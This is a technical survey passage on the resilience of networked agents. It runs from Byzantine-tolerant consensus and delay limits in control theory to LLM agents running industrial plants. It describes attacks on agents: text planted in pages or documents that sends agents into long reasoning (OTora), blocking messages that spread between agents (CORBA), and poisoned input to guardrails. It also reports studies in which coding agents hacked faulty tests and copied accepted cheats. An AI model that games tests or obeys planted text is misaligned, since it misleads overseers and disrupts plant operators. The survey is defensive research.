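For agents that exchange numbers, control theory has a remedy that works without identifying the bad agent. If every agent simply averages what it hears, one agent that never changes its number can eventually pull the whole group to that number. LeBlanc and colleagues' algorithm, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), removes extreme values first. In each round, an agent does the following:

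1. It collects its neighbours' values.
2. It discards the F highest values among those above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It discards the F lowest values among those below its own in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own, which it always keeps.

The average may give some values more weight than others, but every remaining value must count for something.

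Suppose an agent holds 71 and hears 70, 70, 71, 72 and 150, with F = 1. It discards 150 from above and one 70 from below. With equal weights, its new value is

(71 + 70 + 71 + 72) / 4 = 71

Without trimming, it would have averaged all six numbers and moved to 84.

A subtler attacker would send 70 instead of 150. The agent would then receive 70, 70, 70, 71 and 72, discard the 72 and one 70, and move to 70.5. W-MSR cannot prevent this, because it guarantees only that, with at most F bad neighbours per agent, the normal agents' values stay between the lowest and highest values they started with. LeBlanc and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still steer the group to any value in that range. This hardly matters if the range is 70 to 72, but it does if the range is 60 to 90.

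The range guarantee holds for any topology, but agreement depends on how the agents are connected. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. With up to F Byzantine agents, W-MSR guarantees that the normal agents converge on one value if and only if the network of normal agents is (F + 1)-robust. The threshold is F + 1 because an agent may discard F honest values from outside its group and needs one more to move its value towards those outside the group.

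Engineers do not know in advance which agents will go wrong, so they can make the whole network (2F + 1)-robust, which is always enough. A network of six agents that all receive one another's messages is 3-robust, which is enough for F = 1.

Older results set looser conditions for agreement. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), agents can agree when fewer than a third of them are Byzantine and the number of Byzantine agents is less than half the network's connectivity, which is roughly the number of agents someone would have to remove to split the network. But the methods behind these results may require agents to know the wider network, while a W-MSR agent knows only its neighbours.

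LeBlanc and colleagues show the difference with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent receives values from the other three in its group and from two in the other group. The network's connectivity is 5, so the older conditions allow two Byzantine agents. But if one group holds 70, the other holds 80, and F = 2, every agent discards both values from the other group and never changes its own, even though no agent is faulty.

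A computer-checked proof of W-MSR in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) revealed missing steps in the original proof and some imprecision in its main theorem.

### Why trimming transfers badly to language-model agents

Trimming can help language-model agents agree if they exchange only numbers. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked fifteen honest agents, all using a small Llama model, to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. When four Byzantine agents joined, the honest agents agreed in 20% of runs. They agreed in every run when ordinary software trimmed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest. However, the Byzantine agents were told to push towards the extremes, and the filter removes extreme proposals.

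Without a filter, small models often fail at this task even without interference. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran 600 such games without Byzantine agents, and only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger of their two Qwen models reached valid agreement in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%, so today's best models would probably do much better. Adding Byzantine agents mostly prevented agreement rather than leading the group to a bad number.

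Agents in a plant also exchange plans and explanations, which have no highest or lowest value to discard and no safe average. For example, if the conveyor is stuck, one agent may propose sending the plate clockwise and another anticlockwise. Either might work, but there is no plan halfway between them. Unlike a false number, which can only shift an average, a false explanation can also change how the receiver treats later messages.

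A shared model causes another problem, which also affects numbers. W-MSR tolerates any behaviour from up to F agents, but its guarantee does not hold if more than F misbehave. If six agents run on one model and read the same work order, a hidden sentence that hijacks one of them may well hijack several. Suppose it hijacks five, and they all send 150 to the agent that holds 71. With F = 1, that agent discards one 150, keeps the other four and moves to 134.

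### Scoring answers instead of sorting numbers

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts trimming to questions with a definite right answer. In its method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers the question and uses its own model to score its answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring neighbours' answers, but only those that score below its own. It then reads the remaining answers and writes a new one. The group repeats this for six rounds.

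An earlier method relied on each sender's stated confidence, so an attacker could claim to be certain. The new method does not let senders contribute to their own scores.

The guarantee requires an (F + 1)-robust network in which no agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. Under these conditions, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high, by that agent's own scoring, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Discarding answers also never splits the network into isolated parts. This guarantee is weaker than W-MSR's because it ensures neither agreement nor a correct answer. An agent can still keep a wrong answer if the model gives it a high score.

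Most tests used seven agents: four with a strong model, two honest ones with a weaker model, and one attacker. The last row of the table instead has four strong agents and three attackers. The researchers set F to 3 because they counted weak agents as faulty. Classical theory allows only two Byzantine agents out of seven. The table gives the share of questions on which most honest agents reached the right answer, in networks where every agent heard every other.

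| Questions | Strong model | Sender's stated confidence | Receiver's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 49% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark | Qwen3-4B | 47% | 75% |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 93% |

The comparison favors the new method because every attacker falsely claimed complete confidence, which the older method is known to handle badly. The attackers otherwise only repeated a weak model's answers, without arguing for them. In the contest test, the GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every question correctly before talking to the others but only 93% afterwards, so they would have done better to ignore the group. The weaker agents in the MATH-500 test improved from 42% to 55% after talking to the group.

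Lee and colleagues did not test agents that use tools or hold longer conversations. They also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and persist in its error.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

An agent can lead others to misbehave without trying to persuade them. In the 17 experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 20,111 agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The rules prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

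Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat there that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Some team members cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% did. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

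Agents may copy a cheat because the accepted label works as permission, or because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that they cannot pass honestly. Vaid's results support both explanations. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered. The remaining 68% fits the second explanation, because agents could still read the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

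The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

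Apart from the planted cheater, Vaid did not choose who had a cheating neighbour, so some of that gap may come from differences between problems or rounds. The experiments that changed a single label are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. The cheating did not persist in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In a separate test without a network, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. A fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32%.

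Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, compared with 30% without warnings. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the record already labeled the cheat as accepted. The warning also had to be in the team chat, because a similar note in the record had almost no effect.

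The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This does not mean that its developer's models are generally safer. When Hu and colleagues showed models ten passing submissions from an agent that had learned to cheat during training, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The cheat in those ten submissions looked like an ordinary test configuration file. With a cruder cheat, the rate for Opus 4.7 was 18.6%. On hard problems, some cheats kept passing from agent to agent after the original cheater had gone, and the comments justifying one of them became more persuasive as it spread.

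All of this evidence comes from programming, where either a faulty test left agents no honest way to pass or the first agent to cheat had been trained on the trick. Something similar could happen in a plant if an inspection station wrongly rejected good products, though nobody has tested this. One agent might try to get a rejected plate through by reusing an earlier pass result. If the production software accepted it, other agents would find a working example in the log.

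### More agents as more checkers

Adding agents also creates more chances to catch a mistake. Suppose three agents each give a wrong answer 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Let N agents each be right with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right:

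p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With independent agents, this would be p(1 − p)/N. The group's vote is therefore only as steady as a vote of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses this formula and reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model.

| Agents | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.53 | Worth, if ρ = 0.97 |
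|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Even at the low end of that range, a hundred agents built on one model are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. If the model tends towards a particular wrong answer, adding votes only increases the group's confidence in it.

Using different models helps less when they make the same mistakes, as they often do. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated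 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong.

Voting does work when the agents fail in different ways. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a system in which several models reported hazard codes for chemical substances. When they failed, one model typically returned no codes, while another typically left one out. The vote corrected 36 of 37 failures by a single model. The test covered only seven substances, so the lack of overlap between failures may have been partly luck. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a larger test in which a vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

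The alternative to adding agents is to give one agent more time to think. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two in a mathematical model. In this model, voting among many agents works better if they fail together less often than a single agent would fail with unlimited time to think.

In a plant, shared data as well as a shared model can cause agents to make correlated errors, since the same falsified sensor readings would mislead agents from three different companies. A checker is more useful if it has a separate source of data. It should also record its answer before it sees the others' work, since Vaid's agents readily copied what they found in the record.

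A dedicated reviewer can stop a bad result from leaving the group, as Vaid's reviewer nearly always did, but the other agents may still learn from the rejected work if it stays in the record. Hu and colleagues found that a separate reviewing agent reduced the number of cheats delivered but sometimes rejected genuine solutions. On a production line, such a rejection could scrap a good part or delay a needed repair.

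## Availability: slow, exhausted or stalled agents

Plants usually put availability first because a physical process continues when control is lost, and stopping it usually causes problems too. A heated tank keeps warming or cooling while nobody controls it, and a later correction does not save a spoiled batch, whereas a bank can usually process waiting payments after a ten-minute server outage. Restarting a plant can take hours, and a utility's customers still need water and power. Plants do accept a shutdown when people are in danger. The training organisation SANS surveyed nearly 700 industrial security practitioners in 2026, and about 72% of the incidents they reported caused downtime. The longest shutdown lasted a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

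A correct answer that arrives late can be as bad as no answer. Suppose the tank is at 93 °C and warming by half a degree a minute, so the safety switch will cut off the steam at 95 °C in four minutes. An agent that lowers the target in 30 seconds saves the batch, but if it takes five and a half minutes, the switch will already have interrupted production. A late command can also do harm, for example if an agent decides to add steam when the tank is at 70 °C and the command arrives when it is at 84 °C.

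### Which jobs an agent is fast enough for

The deadlines below are engineering rules of thumb, and individual plants differ.

| Job | Example | Usual time allowed | Suitable for a language-model agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Tripping a breaker after a short circuit | Milliseconds to about 0.1 seconds | No |
| Control loop | Holding a motor's speed or a tank's temperature | Milliseconds to a few seconds | No |
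| Supervision | Responding to an alarm or changing a target | Seconds to minutes | Only if the plant can cope without the answer |
| Scheduling | Planning tomorrow's batches | Minutes to days | Yes |

Measured times for agents are much longer than the first two deadlines. In *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026), undisturbed shopping, email and computer tasks took agents 17 to 38 seconds on average, depending on the model and the task. In the Siemens factory simulation, the single agent averaged 163 seconds per challenge. Both figures cover several decisions. A fast model can give one short reply in about a second, but that is still ten times the deadline for a breaker.

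Some temperature loops are slow enough for an agent to control, but a PLC does that job more cheaply and within a predictable time. A language model's response time has no fixed upper limit unless other software imposes one. A system designed around the average response time will miss deadlines whenever a difficult case or a busy server makes a run unusually long.

### Attacks that use little traffic

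The traditional way to make a system unavailable is to flood it with traffic, for example by sending an MQTT broker so many messages that genuine ones no longer get through. Network equipment can often detect the flood and limit how much each sender may transmit.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) contrasts this with attacks in which one ordinary-looking input creates disproportionate work. Such an input passes a traffic limit because the attacker sends very little. In an agent network, it can make a model reason for much longer (reasoning exhaustion) or repeat tool calls, or lead agents to pass a useless instruction to one another (contagious blocking).

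Whether a slower model causes the plant to fail depends on the system around it. Gu and colleagues list several factors, including how much time the system has to spare, whether delays accumulate and what happens after a missed deadline. A tenfold delay may not matter to an agent that plans tomorrow's production, but it can overwhelm one that handles a steady stream of alarms.

Suppose an agent receives one alarm a minute and handles each in 30 seconds, so it is busy half the time. If an attack raises the handling time to five minutes, the agent completes 12 alarms in an hour while 60 arrive, which leaves 48 unfinished. The plant would need five agents to keep up. Even a short attack can leave a backlog that delays later alarms after the model has returned to its normal speed.

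### Reasoning exhaustion in OTora

OTora is an attack that delays an agent without changing its final answer. The attacker puts a short text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. This text leads the agent to open another page, controlled by the attacker, that contains a demanding reasoning problem. The agent works on the problem before it resumes its task. The page also contains advice to reason at length in later steps, and this advice remains in the agent's history.

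Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can influence the text an agent reads or the instructions that other software passes to it. The stronger version of the attack also requires full access to the model, which anyone has if the model is open-weight, while the weaker version requires only the ability to send it queries. The attacker wants the task to succeed, because an obviously wrong action might trigger a safeguard that ends the run early.

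The tests covered a shopping agent, an email agent and an agent that operates a computer. The table gives the range across the three once the attack page was in use.

| Model | Normal time | Time under attack | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17–20 s | 170–200 s | 91–93% | 91–94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30–38 s | 325–360 s | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28–34 s | 310–345 s | 96% | 96% |

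Running time grew by a factor of 9 to 11, while accuracy stayed about the same. The two larger models also produced about ten times as many reasoning tokens as usual, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a little over five times as many.

With full access to the model, Li and colleagues got the agent to open the page in 89% to 95% of attempts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they could only query, the rate was 39% to 58%. Once the agent opened the page, the problem on it took effect in 73% to 92% of cases. They estimate the overall success rate by multiplying the rates for the two stages, which gives roughly 87% for the shopping agent on Llama and 48% for the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Preparing the text that triggered the visit cost only $9.75 for the GPT-3.5 Turbo agent.

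These models are now old, and current models that resist hidden instructions better would probably open the attacker's page less often. A plant can also block its agents from outside websites. The attacker would then have to put the whole problem in a work order or another document, and Li and colleagues found such channels less reliable because software often shortens or summarises long texts.

Ordinary monitoring may miss the attack because it checks for forbidden actions, wrong answers or a change of goal, and the attack causes none of these. The agent is visibly slow, but it would also be slow on a difficult task. A strict limit on time or tokens would interrupt some legitimate work, and a generous one would still allow smaller, repeated delays.

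Plant engineers often know when they need an agent's answer, which gives them an advantage over the operators of an online shop. They can use a timer to detect a missed deadline, whether an attack or a difficult task caused it. But the timer only lets the system treat a late answer as missing, so the equipment still needs a safe way to continue without it.

### Tool-call loops

An agent can also lose time by repeating work in a loop, as the Siemens orchestrator did with the defective blocks. An attacker who controls a tool or its description can cause a similar loop.

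A tool can exhaust an agent even when its output is true. *OverServe* (2026) describes a status tool that truthfully reported updates which continued whether or not anyone checked. An agent using a Qwen model completed its task with five tool calls when the status was stable. When the status kept changing, the agent made 40 calls, 36 of them to the status tool, and reached its turn limit every time. The attack also added a sentence to the agent's task, but the runs with a stable status included the same sentence, so the changing status caused the difference. Many industrial readings change constantly, and an agent that waits for one to settle could get stuck in the same loop without any attack.

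Contradictory tool descriptions can have a similar effect. In an attack from *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), one tool's description required the agent to refresh its session after connecting to a database, but the refresh cancelled the connection. The agent followed the instructions, failed and started again. The risk was greater for agents that write and rerun whole programs automatically. When an agent makes one tool call at a time, a person has more chances to interrupt.

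A limit on the number of calls stops both loops but does not complete the task, and it may miss subtler waste. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious MCP server that keeps the usual function names and changes only its text, so that agents take a long and expensive route to a successful result.

### Blocking that spreads between agents

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a message that led an agent to keep producing the same useless response and to forward the message to its neighbours, which could then do the same. The message looked harmless, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests offered little protection.

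The researchers tested groups of three, five and ten agents in two common software frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. In the first experiment, all agents shared their conversation. With ten agents, the CORBA attack blocked between 30% and 92% of them, depending on the framework and model. It reached its peak in about two turns, while a simpler message that told agents to repeat their last action took three to four. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, the simpler message blocked slightly more of the ten agents than CORBA did.

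A second experiment restricted who could message whom. The ranges cover four models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Topology | Agents blocked | Turns to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Star (one central agent) | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Ring | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Random connections | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 |

Blocking spread fastest in the star, the shape of an orchestrator arrangement. A peer-to-peer factory with stations around a belt is closer to a ring. The difference was only a turn or so, which would give an operator little extra time. The agents mostly held conversations and did not run equipment, and all four models are out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current plant. The experiment still shows that a compromised agent can disable others without sending them a false reading or a dangerous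 command.

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) later presented a defence against attacks that spread through messages. It checks messages and restricts agents' access according to how trustworthy it rates them. The defence stopped 94.8% of attacks on average, usually within a second, excluding the agents' own processing time. It worked best in a mesh, where agents have many connections, and less well in chains and rings. The tests covered attacks that spread through agents generally, so they do not show how well the defence would stop CORBA. Other researchers showed that one slow request to a shared service can hold up a whole group of agents, even if they never pass the request on.

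### One service behind many agents

Many deployments use a second language model as a guardrail that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents. The text resembled the guardrail's list of safety checks, so the guardrail treated it as more checks to complete and reasoned for much longer.

The attack increased the number of tokens by a factor of 13 to 63 across eight models, while six older methods increased it by a factor of at most 1.2. In the worst case in a multi-agent system, a response took 148 times as long as usual. Requests from other agents waited behind it, so a single poisoned document could delay agents that had never read it. The maximum slowdown was 18-fold for a desktop agent and 36-fold for a programming agent.

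A stronger guardrail model did not solve the problem, because it sometimes followed the extra checks more closely. With a token limit, an attacker could bypass the check if the system allowed actions once the guardrail ran out of tokens, or stop legitimate work if the system blocked them.

The model service is another shared point of failure. A lost internet connection or an outage at the provider cuts every agent off from a cloud model. Running the model on site removes this dependence, but the agents may still share one graphics processor, as the peers did in the Siemens tests.

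Separate services can cause more downtime than a shared one. Suppose a service works 99% of the time and all six stations on a production line need their agents. With one shared service, the line stops for about four days a year. With six separate and independent services, all six work 0.99⁶ = 94.1% of the time, so the line stops for about 21 days a year. Separate services help if the remaining agents can take over the missing agent's work or if the line can run without it.

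A backup service is more useful for a line that needs every agent. If two independent services each work 99% of the time and all agents can switch between them, both are down only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Two models on the same cloud do not provide this benefit if they share a data centre or login service. Engineers also have to decide in advance whether the backup may receive the plant's data.

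Cloud connections to industrial equipment already exist. In a separate SANS survey on AI threats, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could do so. The survey did not limit AI to language models, so these figures do not measure how many plants use LLM agents.

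A cyberattack in 2025 disabled software from Collins Aerospace and caused flight cancellations and delays for weeks. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) uses the case to argue for rapid recovery or manual alternatives when a third party runs a critical system.

### What the equipment does when its agent falls silent

A PLC can respond to a missing agent by holding the last value, stopping the equipment or reverting to fixed logic. If nobody has chosen a response, the interface may determine it. If the agent sets a motor's speed, the PLC will normally keep that speed until it receives another. In the Siemens factory, each call moves a plate only one step, so the conveyor stops when the calls stop.

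When its agent stops responding, a cooling-water pump can often hold its last speed for a while, but this becomes dangerous if the equipment it cools starts to produce more heat. Stopping the pump would usually be worse. A PLC could instead run it at full speed or adjust its speed to the measured temperature, which wastes some electricity but does not need an agent. A pump that fills a tank would need a different fallback, because full speed could make the tank overflow.

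Stopping is usually the safest choice for a conveyor, because products pile up if it holds its last speed while the next station is blocked. But a conveyor that carries food through an oven cannot just stop with the heat on. Fixed logic could block new items, move the remaining food out of the oven and then stop the conveyor. It would need a sensor to confirm that there is space at the exit.

A safe fallback is harder to choose for a chemical dosing unit. Suppose the unit adds 200 grams of chlorine an hour to a water flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, which gives 2 milligrams per litre. If the flow halves while the unit holds its last value, the concentration doubles to 4 milligrams per litre. If the unit stops but the water keeps flowing, customers may receive water without enough disinfectant. A PLC can keep the dose proportional to the flow, but the right proportion may change if the incoming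 water becomes dirtier. At some point the plant has to stop the water as well or ask a person to decide.

No default response to a silent agent is safe for all three machines, and an attacker can exploit whichever one the engineers choose. If the conveyor stops when its agent goes silent, an attacker can stop production by delaying that agent. If the dosing rate stays unchanged, an attacker can cause a wrong dose by delaying the agent just before the water flow changes. Delaying an agent does not require write access to the PLC.

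The PLC also has to detect when the agent has stopped working. Engineers often use a watchdog, a timer that starts the fallback unless it receives a regular signal. If that signal only confirms that the agent's software is running, the software may keep sending it while the model is stuck, so the timer should measure the time since the last valid decision. The time limit must allow for normal delays and still leave the machine enough time to react. After the fallback begins, the PLC should reject old commands, since the agent may finish its answer late and send a command for conditions that no longer exist.

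Interruptions can also break coordination between agents even when each machine has a safe fallback, and control theory sets limits on how often they can occur and how long they can last. Few organisations seem to have yet identified where such failures matter. In a survey sponsored by two security vendors, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026).

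### Running the plant by hand

If fixed logic cannot handle the situation, people have to take over. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an American industry group, warned in November 2026 that only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026) summarises the coalition's report in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

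The 15% figure comes from the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), the same survey that found frequent downtime after incidents. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure* (2026) reports that the survey asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control, such as SCADA. Another 34% said their processes could partially do so and 40% did not know, so the 15% figure does not mean that the other 85% would fail.

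Security leaders were more confident. In a smaller sample, all who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the whole office network. Of these, 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time and 38% to run indefinitely on isolated industrial systems. The two groups answered different questions, but the gap suggests some leaders may be counting on skills their staff have not practised. Plant managers, engineers and operators had to take part in only 58% of the leaders' exercises.

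Earlier surveys suggest that having a plan does not guarantee being able to carry it out. In 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation during an incident. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) found that only about a third tested or simulated recovery procedures for industrial systems, and 31% kept instructions for cyber incidents at each site. The questions changed from year to year, so the figures do not establish a decline.

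None of these surveys covered the loss of an LLM agent. Losing an agent would usually be easier to handle than losing SCADA, because operators would still have their screens and the PLCs would still run. The difference shrinks if a plant gives its agents most of the supervisory work and stops training people to do it. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents already said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response to an incident or create a severe operational risk.

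## Delay and denial of service in the theory of multi-agent control

A timer and a fallback can protect a machine when its own agent stops responding. Machines that must stay synchronized are harder to protect, because each one's next action depends on messages from the others that may arrive late or not at all. Control theorists have calculated how much delay and interruption such groups can tolerate. In their work, an "agent" is any device that follows a fixed formula, such as a networked pump controller, and no language model is involved.

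### Agreement by averaging

Suppose several pumps feed one water main and should all run at the same speed. Each pump's controller hears the speeds of some of the others, its neighbours, and moves its own speed towards theirs. Theorists call this process consensus. If xᵢ is the speed of pump i, the simplest rule is

rate of change of xᵢ = sum of (xⱼ − xᵢ) over all neighbours j

In a simple example, three pumps in a line run at 50%, 60% and 80% of full speed. The middle pump receives the speeds of both others, and the outer two receive only the middle pump's speed. Each pump changes its speed at a rate equal to the sum of the differences between the speeds it receives and its own. The first pump therefore speeds up at a rate of 60 − 50 = 10, the middle one speeds up at (50 − 60) + (80 − 60) = 10, and the third slows down at 80 − 60 = 20. These changes add up to zero, so the average speed stays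 at 63.3%, and all three pumps end up there. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) shows that agents following this rule reach the average of their starting values in any connected network with two-way links.

The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes who hears whom. Each diagonal entry is an agent's number of neighbours. Elsewhere, an entry is −1 if two agents are linked and 0 if they are not. For the three pumps, it is:

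| | Pump 1 | Pump 2 | Pump 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pump 1** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Pump 2** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Pump 3** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the list of speeds and reversing the signs gives the three rates above.

The eigenvalues of the Laplacian also determine how fast disagreements disappear. Each nonzero eigenvalue is the rate at which one pattern of disagreement shrinks while keeping its shape. If pump 1 is too fast and pump 3 too slow by the same amount, the pattern shrinks at a rate of 1. If the middle pump differs from both outer ones, it receives two corrections at once, and the pattern shrinks at a rate of 3. The remaining eigenvalue, 0, belongs to the case where all speeds are equal and nothing changes. Any disagreement is a mixture of these patterns, so the speed of agreement depends on the slowest one, whose rate is the second-smallest eigenvalue.

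### How much delay agreement can survive

Now suppose that every message takes a time τ to arrive. Each controller compares its neighbours' old speeds with its own speed from the same moment, so all the values in the formula are out of date by τ. Olfati-Saber and Murray proved in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004) that agents on a fixed, connected network with two-way links still reach the average if, and only if,

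τ < π / (2λ)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian.

The reason is that a late correction responds to an error that has since changed. Let a be the size of one pattern of disagreement. With the delay, it follows

rate of change of a(t) = −λ a(t − τ)

Suppose a(t) = cos(λt). Its rate of change is then −λ sin(λt), while the formula gives −λ cos(λt − λτ). The two are equal when λτ = π/2, which means each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. At that delay, the oscillation continues at the same size. With a shorter delay it dies out, and with a longer one it grows. The pattern with the largest λ oscillates fastest, so it is the first to become unstable as the delay increases.

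In *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications*, Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate simulated three agents with a largest eigenvalue of 3, as for the three pumps. The delay limit is π/6, or about 0.524 time units. The agents agreed with a delay of 0.51, but their disagreement grew with a delay of 0.53.

The same paper extends the result to delays that differ between links or vary over time. If each link has its own constant delay, the agents are certain to agree if every delay is below π/(2λ), and they may still agree if one is longer. In the simulation, they agreed with a delay of 0.1 on one part of the network and 0.7 on another. If all messages share a delay that varies over time, the limit drops slightly, to 3/(2λ).

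The limit depends on agents using their own old values. An agent could instead compare its neighbours' old values with its own current one. *Distributed Decision Through Self-Synchronizing Sensor Networks in the Presence of Propagation Delays* (Scutari, Barbarossa and Pescosolido, 2007) explains that such rules can lead to agreement under any finite delay, but that the delays influence the agreed value. This may be acceptable for pumps that only need to match, but it is worse for sensors meant to report an average temperature. Scutari and colleagues designed a two-step procedure to remove the bias.

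### Six agents in a ring, a star and a complete network

The layout of the network affects both the delay limit and the speed of agreement. In a ring of six agents, each communicates with two neighbours. In a star, one central agent communicates with the other five, which communicate only with it. In a complete network, every agent communicates with all the others.

| | Ring | Star | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
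| Links | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Longest delay, in time units | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Second-smallest eigenvalue | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The ring's largest eigenvalue belongs to the pattern in which every other agent is too high and the rest are too low. If each agent is off by 1, it differs from both neighbours by 2, so its correction is 4. In the star's corresponding pattern, the centre is off in one direction and all the other agents are off in the opposite direction, so the centre receives five corrections at once.

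Without delay, the complete network agrees six times as fast as the ring or the star. The star has the worst combination, since it is as slow as the ring and as sensitive to delay as the complete network. For this reason, Olfati-Saber and colleagues warn engineers against building networks around heavily connected agents. The orchestrator arrangement in the Siemens factory has the shape of a star.

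This warning assumes that the strength of each correction is fixed. Engineers can usually reduce it by multiplying the sum in the averaging rule by a number k, called the gain. The gain multiplies every eigenvalue, so the condition becomes

k < π / (2λτ)

For a ring with a delay of 5 seconds, k must stay below π/(2 × 4 × 5), or about 0.079 per second. If a pump's two neighbours each run 10 percentage points faster, its controller may then raise its speed by at most about 1.6 points per second. For the star and the complete network, the limit on k is 0.052.

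A lower gain slows agreement. With the gain set to half its limit, the delay formula gives about 90 seconds for the ring to remove 99% of a disagreement, 150 seconds for the star and 50 seconds for the complete network. The complete network is still the fastest after its gain has been reduced, but it needs 15 links.
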